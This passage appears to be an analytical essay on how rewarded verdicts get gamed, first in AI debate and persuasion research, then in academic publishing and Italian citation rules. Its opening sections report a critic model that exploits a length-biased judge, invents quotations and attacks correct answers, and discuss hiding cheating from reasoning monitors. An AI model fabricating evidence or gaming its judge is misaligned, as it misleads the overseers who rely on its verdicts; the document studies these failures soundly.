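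The critic also exploited the judge, which was biased towards long texts. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error at length. They think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded the critic for making the solver lose, so it learned to find fault with everything.

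When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. The solver's accuracy still improved in these debates, perhaps because a correct solution is easier to defend, even against a dishonest critic. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues describe, solvers also became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections.

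So debate can train a better solver even if many of the arguments are bad. That is enough if developers want only the solver, but not if they want a critic whose warnings people can trust. The critic improved only slowly when the researchers rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, whichever side that favoured.

All of these results are about mathematics, where the judge can work out some answers alone. Flash Lite solved about two-thirds of the problems without help. A judge of a policy proposal or a philosophical argument has no answer to compare with, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be much harder to recognise in such cases.

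### What debate does for human judges

Carro and colleagues tested human judges on subjects few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Their five experiments with people had 507 participants in total. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

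Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement is partly due to the debate group's low starting point, because a group that starts at 41% will move towards 50% if people change their minds at random after reading an argument. Random changes can't take it to 57.6%, so the debates probably helped. But the two groups ended only nine points apart, and the debate group was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

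Language models gained less consistently from judging debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, narrowly short of statistical significance. Panels of human judges did best with weighted voting, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining judges significantly helped panels of language models. When panel members came from the same model and discussed the question, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

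*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can lead the judge to the right answer through accurate statements and still leave a misleading impression, because the debaters choose what to include and how to frame it. For example, a judge might correctly conclude that a medicine lowers blood pressure but wrongly think the effect is large.

Debate is still mainly a research method. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar supervision methods in production.

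### How persuasive AI systems already are

If skill at persuasion grows faster than the advantage of being right, the judge will learn less from a debate, as when an exceptionally fluent debater argues about the origin of Covid-19. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and others found that methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were more persuasive than elite debaters. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the political issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a debater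 or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to debaters moved 8.3 points towards the assigned position, and those who talked to AI systems moved 4.6 points further.

The AI systems' main advantage seems to be volume. They replied within a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly human speed and length, it lost its lead over the debaters, who had been coached by then. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

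Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These percentages are rough because there were only 13 groups. People also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with whether they thought the other side had made things up.

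Training that rewards persuasion would therefore reward making more claims, whether or not they were true. Kenton and colleagues had the same problem when their critic won by writing at length, and they solved it similarly, by limiting the number of words.

Unlike in debate, nobody argued against the AI system in the persuasion experiments. This makes them closer to consultancy, which also did badly in the tests with human judges. The experiments also concerned political opinions, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake. Among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about political opinions, but less so about training, where the judge's verdict changes the system immediately and nobody checks months later whether the judge still agrees.

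### Keeping one measure out of the reward

Kenton and colleagues had an answer key that played no part in training, so they could see that the solver was fooling the judge. Developers without an answer key can keep other evidence out of the reward. OpenAI says it doesn't show its graders the model's written reasoning, the notes a model produces before it answers. If graders marked down notes that mentioned cheating, training could produce a model that cheats without mentioning it. When the notes don't affect the score, training is less likely to teach the model to make them look good, so they are more likely to reveal a problem.

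The protection is incomplete. The same model writes the notes and the answer, so habits that training rewards in one may spread to the other. The measure also needs different weaknesses from the one used in the reward. Liu and colleagues kept gpt-oss-120b out of the reward, but the judges they used in the reward had learned to imitate it, so the trick that fooled those judges also fooled gpt-oss-120b.

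Developers can also turn a separate measure into a target by retraining until a system passes it. Suppose nine out of ten training runs produce a system that cheats, and reading a system's notes exposes 90% of the cheating systems and never flags an honest one. A developer who discards every exposed system and trains again until one passes will end up with a cheating system 47% of the time. If the developer instead uses the warnings to find and fix the fault in the grader, so that only one run in ten produces a cheating system, about 1% of the systems that pass will be cheating.

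## Do existing incentives already have this effect

People who want to reward verdicts openly, for example by letting anyone bet on them, have a reply to the worry about gaming:

1. Scholars, experts and AI developers already receive jobs, grants, status and sales for favourable verdicts.
2. They already game those verdicts.
3. A new, explicit reward would add little to the gaming, or would draw people's effort towards a judge who is harder to fool.
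4. The risk of gaming is therefore no special objection to rewarding verdicts openly.

Hardly anyone disputes that scientists are rewarded for publishing more, and the rewards may be growing. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) cite figures showing that evolutionary biologists hired in 2013 by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, had 22 publications on average, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005.

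Robin Hanson, who proposed betting on the judgments of future historians, thinks that academics, and the students, journalists and patrons who support them, care less about intellectual progress than about what *Intellectual Prestige Futures* calls "affiliation with credentialed impressiveness". He sees a sign of this in how few journals wanted to use prediction markets to estimate which of their submissions would replicate. In *More Academic Prestige Futures*, he adds that patrons between 1600 and 1800 funded science mainly through prizes and infrastructure. Prestigious scientific societies then pushed for grants, which give scientists more freedom but which he considers worse for progress.

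There are other explanations for both. Editors may have doubted the markets' accuracy, and a grant can buy a microscope before there is any discovery to reward. But Hanson's argument requires only that prestige already strongly influences what academics do, even if they also care about truth.

One reader objected that scientists would learn which features raise a paper's price and would p-hack to get them. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied below the post that "this problem already exists now", so his proposal could still be an improvement as long as it didn't make the problem worse. That condition needs evidence, because gaming can increase even in a field that already has a lot of it.

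### Worse methods without any cheating

The excess of barely significant results and researchers' own admissions leave little doubt that some people game journals' preference for positive findings. Smaldino and McElreath show that a field's methods can deteriorate even if everyone is honest.

"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" simulates 100 laboratories that test new hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones. Each laboratory has an effort level, e, from 1 to 100, which represents all the care that prevents false positives. Careful work takes longer, so a laboratory starts a study in each period with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. If its power is W, its false positive rate is W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

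After each period, one of the older laboratories closes and a new one opens. The new laboratory copies the methods of one that has published a lot, with occasional small random changes. Methods that lead to more publications spread because the laboratories using them train more of the next generation, not because anyone decides to cut corners. The table applies the formulas to three laboratories with 80% power over 1,000 periods.

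| Effort | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | Share of papers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (the starting level) | 625 | 50 | 28 | 64% |
| 15 | 765 | 61 | 138 | 31% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 12% |

The laboratory with an effort of 15 publishes 199 papers, while the careful one publishes 78. The first also publishes more true findings, so even an employer who could count only true findings would prefer it. When Smaldino and McElreath held power constant and let effort vary, average effort fell and the share of false findings rose.

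They then let laboratories repeat one another's studies, under rules that should have favoured careful work. Every replication was publishable and worth half as much as a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed. When they made half of all studies replications, effort fell more slowly but eventually reached its minimum. A severe penalty doesn't help much if it is rare. If each paper has a 1% chance of a replication attempt, a laboratory with 20 papers has an 82% chance that nobody will check any of them, and the most successful laboratories will be those that cut corners and were never caught.

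Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation and got the same results with one exception. A coding error had made the original laboratories use the starting replication rate instead of their own. Without the error, there was a short burst of replication. In their correction (2023), Smaldino and McElreath say the error doesn't affect their conclusions.

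A more serious objection is that the laboratories in the model can't improve their choice of hypotheses. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) let laboratories spend effort on theory, which leads them to hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Stewart and Plotkin find that better science can then survive the pressure to publish. Surprisingly, laboratories that can choose between a better and a worse set of hypotheses do better science than laboratories that get the better set without any effort.

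Judging by Smaldino and McElreath's formulas, better hypotheses would reduce the advantage of careless work but not remove it. If half of the hypotheses were true, a careful laboratory (effort 75) would publish 266 papers, more than the 199 of a careless laboratory (effort 15) that tests long shots. But a careless laboratory with equally good hypotheses would publish 382. Its advantage over the careful one would be 44%, compared with 155% when both test long shots. If journals also published negative results, as they do with registered reports, the advantage would fall to 22%, because output would then depend only on the number of studies.

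The model also leaves out readers, though a hiring committee may read the papers and a laboratory can get a reputation for results that don't hold up. As evidence from real research, Smaldino and McElreath cite reviews of studies published between 1960 and 2011, which put the average power to detect a small effect at only 24%, with no improvement over the period. That would fit a field where selection had already lowered power before 1960, but also one where large samples have always been too expensive. Smaldino and McElreath call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and suspect that some researchers respond to incentives deliberately while others just inherit bad habits. According to *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility*, Higginson and Munafò reached a similar result with another model, in which researchers do best for their careers by running small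 studies with 10% to 40% power.

The simulation somewhat supports the claim that a further reward would add little. In it, new laboratories copy the most successful one in a random sample of ten. Doubling the reward for every paper would not change the laboratories' ranking, so effort would fall just as fast. But this applies only to people whose careers already depend on publishing more than their rivals.

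### Italy's citation thresholds

The best way to learn what a new reward adds is to study one that began on a known date. A 2010 Italian law required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to obtain national accreditation first. In the sciences and engineering, candidates generally had to pass thresholds on two of three measures: journal articles, citations and the h-index. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. The thresholds were initially the medians for professors who already held the rank, and self-citations counted. The government announced the criteria in 2011 and held the first round in 2012.

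*Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) compares Italy with ten other rich countries on inwardness, the share of citations to a country's papers that come from that country. Between 2000 and 2008, Italy's inwardness rose by 1.8 percentage points and the average for the other ten rose by 1.2. Between 2008 and 2016, Italy's rose by 8.3 points, to about 31%, and the others' average rose by 3.6. From the first period to the second, Italy's increase grew by about four points more than the others' did.

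The acceleration began around 2010, slightly before the new rules. Baccini and colleagues explain that a citation made in 2012 counts towards the year of the older paper it cites, so a change in habits also shows up in earlier years. The published version of *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* argues by elimination that the cause was strategic citation, either of one's own papers or within groups of Italians who cite one another. More international collaboration would also raise inwardness, but collaboration did not rise unusually in Italy. Narrower specialisation could raise it too. Baccini and colleagues have no direct evidence against this, but they consider it implausible that researchers in nearly every field specialised at once.

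The differences between fields don't fit the promotion rules very well. Italy had the largest increase of any country in 23 of 27 fields. These included economics, where the promotion rules didn't use citations, but not physics, where researchers had to meet citation thresholds. Economists may have been responding to a national research assessment, introduced around the same time, that also relied heavily on citations. If not, part of the increase must have had another cause.

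Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, also criticise the inwardness measure. If an Italian and an American write a paper together, every American citation of it counts as Italian. Inwardness also covers researchers outside universities, who have little interest in academic promotion. It can rise simply because foreigners cite Italian work less.

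A study of 15,037 Italian science professors found that their average number of self-citations per paper rose from 1.74 in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017. After adjusting for factors such as how many earlier papers a professor could cite, the study estimated the increase at 9.5%, or about one extra self-citation for every six papers.

| Position around the first round of accreditation | Reason to want more citations afterwards | Increase in self-citation rate |
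|---|---|---|
| Assistant or associate professor, not accredited | Still needed accreditation | 15.0% |
| Full professor | Only to qualify for accreditation committees | 9.9% |
| Assistant professor, accredited | A later promotion to full professor | 4.2% |
| Associate professor, accredited | None for accreditation | 3.3% |

The professors with the most to gain increased their self-citations the most, as one would expect if the rules were responsible. But the accredited professors had unusually high self-citation rates beforehand, because accreditation in 2012 depended partly on citations, including self-citations. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from those rates returning to normal. Full professors are a better comparison group because they had reached the top rank before the reform. If their 9.9% increase reflects a general trend, the need for accreditation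 added only about 5% to the unaccredited professors' rate. If some full professors were also citing themselves more to qualify for committees, the effect was larger than that.

About 59% of professors raised their rate, but only 22 out of 14,259 raised it by an extraordinary amount. Abramo and colleagues point out that a higher rate isn't proof of gaming, since someone who knows that citations count may take more care to credit relevant earlier work.

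*The practice of self-citations* (Peroni, Ciancarini and colleagues, 2019) examined 35,673 articles by people who took part in the 2012 round. Self-citations rose afterwards in 21 of 24 disciplines, but only ten had an increase large enough to suggest that the new rules had an effect. ANVUR, the agency that sets the thresholds, paid for part of the study.

*The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations* (D'Antuono and Ciavarella, 2019) looked at about 2,300 Italians on a list of the world's most cited scientists in 2017. Most cited themselves about as much as their German, French and Japanese counterparts. However, 2.1% of the Italians cited themselves more often than everyone else cited them, compared with 0.2% to 0.6% in the five other countries. Scientists on such a list have the least need to inflate their citations, since most should pass the thresholds easily. D'Antuono and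 Ciavarella suspect that the effect is concentrated among less cited researchers, and they advise the agency to ignore self-citations.

The studies suggest that the reward changed behaviour, but not by much. They don't settle whether the reform was a mistake, because Italian promotions had also been manipulated before it. Abramo and colleagues recall that *concorso*, the Italian word for promotion competitions, had become known abroad for favouritism and nepotism. One extra self-citation for every six papers may be an acceptable side effect of a rule that makes it harder for professors to appoint their protégés.

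None of these studies measures whether appointments improved. D'Antuono and Ciavarella credit ANVUR's evaluations for Italy's strong showing in the 2017 list, which contained 11.5% more Italians than a similar list based on whole careers. The other five countries all had fewer people in the 2017 list than in the career list. But the two lists cover different kinds of achievement, so comparing them doesn't show how Italy changed after the reform.

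### Other countries and cash for papers

Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, extended the comparison to 50 countries. In most of them, the share of domestic citations fell over time. Twelve, including Italy, Indonesia, Russia, Egypt and Colombia, had unusual trends, and Baccini and Petrovich found that all twelve had policies that directly or indirectly rewarded citations.

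This makes it less likely that Italy was a fluke, but it is weaker evidence than the number of countries suggests, because Baccini and Petrovich identified the unusual countries first and then looked for policies that might explain them. A stricter test would list every country with such a policy, note when it began, and then check the citations. A growing research system also gives its researchers more domestic papers to cite, which can raise the domestic share without any gaming.

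Some institutions have paid researchers directly for publishing. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) compared submissions to the journal *Science* from different countries. Researchers in countries that introduced cash bonuses submitted more papers, but their papers were no more likely to be accepted. Researchers everywhere already had a strong incentive to publish in *Science*. The bonuses evidently added to it, but the result was mostly more work for editors.

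Chinese universities were known for the largest bonuses, sometimes over $100,000 for a single paper in *Nature* or *Science*. In February 2020 the government told them to stop basing rewards directly on such publications. The effect of ending the bonuses is hard to isolate, because the government also told universities to rely less on publication counts in hiring and promotion, and the pandemic disrupted research in the same months.

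Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts are a more recent case and easier to interpret. Before they launched, probably few people had much reason to care about the price at the end of each five-minute window. Dai and colleagues found that last-second orders rose by about half after the launch. This increase isn't comparable with the increase in self-citations in Italy, where citations already mattered to a scientist's reputation. But the contrast between the two cases fits the idea that a new reward does most harm to a measure that people previously had little reason to influence.

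### How much the next increase matters

The small model of gaming gives the same prediction. With the same variances as before, the squared correlation between verdict and quality is 1 / (1.25 + b²), where b is the reward per point. The last column shows, in the model's points, how much more effort the average author wastes on gaming.

| Increase in reward | Squared correlation before and after | Drop | Share of the remaining information lost | Extra effort spent on gaming |
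|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 0.80, 0.44 | 0.36 | 44% | 1.5 |
| From 1 to 2 | 0.44, 0.19 | 0.25 | 57% | 4.5 |
| From 2 to 3 | 0.19, 0.10 | 0.09 | 49% | 7.5 |

The drop from 0 to 1 is about four times as large as the drop from 2 to 3, so the reply is strongest for verdicts that already carry high rewards, such as acceptance by a leading journal, and weakest for those that carry none. Examples of the latter are the opinion of a careful reader who checks claims out of curiosity and a temperature reading at an airport.

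Even where rewards are high, though, the last two columns give the reply less support. Going from 2 to 3 removes about half of the information a reader could still get from the verdict, and it adds five times as much wasted effort as going from 0 to 1. If a journal's decisions are already a poor guide to quality, little information is left to lose, but its authors can still waste a lot of time.

Raising b from 0 to 0.1 lowers the squared correlation by less than 0.01, about as much as raising b from 3 to 3.1. Raising b from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the squared correlation by nearly 0.05. Adding a token prize for a verdict that had no reward is therefore fairly safe, but a sponsor who sees no harm from it shouldn't assume that a prize ten times as large will also be harmless.

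These figures describe a reward added to existing ones. Replacing the old judge with a better one can be an improvement. Suppose authors face a reward of 2 for a verdict that some can game much more easily than others. If universities moved the whole reward to a new judge for whom the variance in ease of gaming was a quarter as large, the squared correlation would rise from 0.19 to 0.44. But they would have to stop relying on the old verdict, because if they hired people on both their market price and their publication record, candidates would have reason to game both.

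### What changes besides the size of the reward

An explicit reward can also bring in people whom the existing incentives never reached. The people who threatened an Israeli reporter over a missile bet, for example, weren't journalists competing with him for his job. A scholar who gains from a favourable verdict, by contrast, usually has a reputation to protect. If each point of inflation earns her 1 but carries an expected loss of reputation worth 0.8, then in the model she games as if the reward were 0.2. A stranger with the same reward and no reputation to lose games five times as much, if gaming is equally easy for both.

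Anonymity can free insiders from the same restraint. A professor who pressed a committee to approve her own student's grant would embarrass herself if colleagues found out why. But she could bet under another name on several grants in which she had no known interest, then recommend them to the committee as a disinterested expert.

Deadlines matter because a false impression has to last only until a contract settles, whereas a reputation builds up over years. Short deadlines are therefore convenient for manipulators, but sponsors have good reason to want them because they also make rewards more effective for honest people. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) includes immediacy among the desirable features of a metric, since people respond better to rapid feedback than to a bonus at the end of the year.

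The most lasting harm may come from attaching rewards to the last independent check. Replications are a good test of published findings partly because only the original authors have much at stake in them. If large markets paid out on replications, many more people would have a stake in the results, perhaps including the person running the replication. The markets might still predict replications well, but it would be harder to find out whether the replications themselves were right.

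Something similar could have happened in Italy, where candidates who passed the thresholds still needed the approval of a committee of five. Baccini and colleagues warn that in such mixed systems the numbers may dominate the experts' judgment. They also conclude that using several indicators, as is often recommended, didn't prevent gaming. That isn't surprising, since two of the three indicators depended on citations and one self-citation could raise both.

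### Auditing and exposing errors

An important advantage of open rewards over informal ones is that outsiders can study them. Italy published its thresholds and their starting date, so several teams could estimate the effect and argue about it. Nobody could do the same for a professor's private promise to support a friend. Manheim notes that managers who claim to promote people on metrics can hide their real reasons by applying the metrics selectively. A published formula with a public record of payments makes that harder.

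An audit can also lead to a fix, as Dai and colleagues' study of Bitcoin trading did at Polymarket. Italy could make a similarly easy fix by ignoring self-citations, but that would not stop colleagues from citing one another.

Publishing the formula also shows people exactly what to game. Manheim discusses keeping metrics secret, choosing among them at random, or settling on one only after the work is done. Secrecy makes gaming harder, but it gives people reason to suspect unfair treatment and may make it hard for them to learn what the sponsor wants. Random selection from a published list is a reasonable compromise, since outsiders can still check the list and the draw.

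Open rewards can also pay people to expose errors, which universities seldom do. A researcher who shows that a famous finding is false may get a publication, but she may also make enemies. If there were a market on the finding, she could sell 1,000 contracts at 60 cents before publishing her criticism. If the criticism convinced the judge and the contracts settled at 20 cents, she would make $400. In a larger market, the profit could pay for a serious investigation.

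But she would make the same $400 if her criticism were wrong and the judge believed it. So paying critics brings the verdict closer to the truth only if the judge can tell a real error from an invented one.
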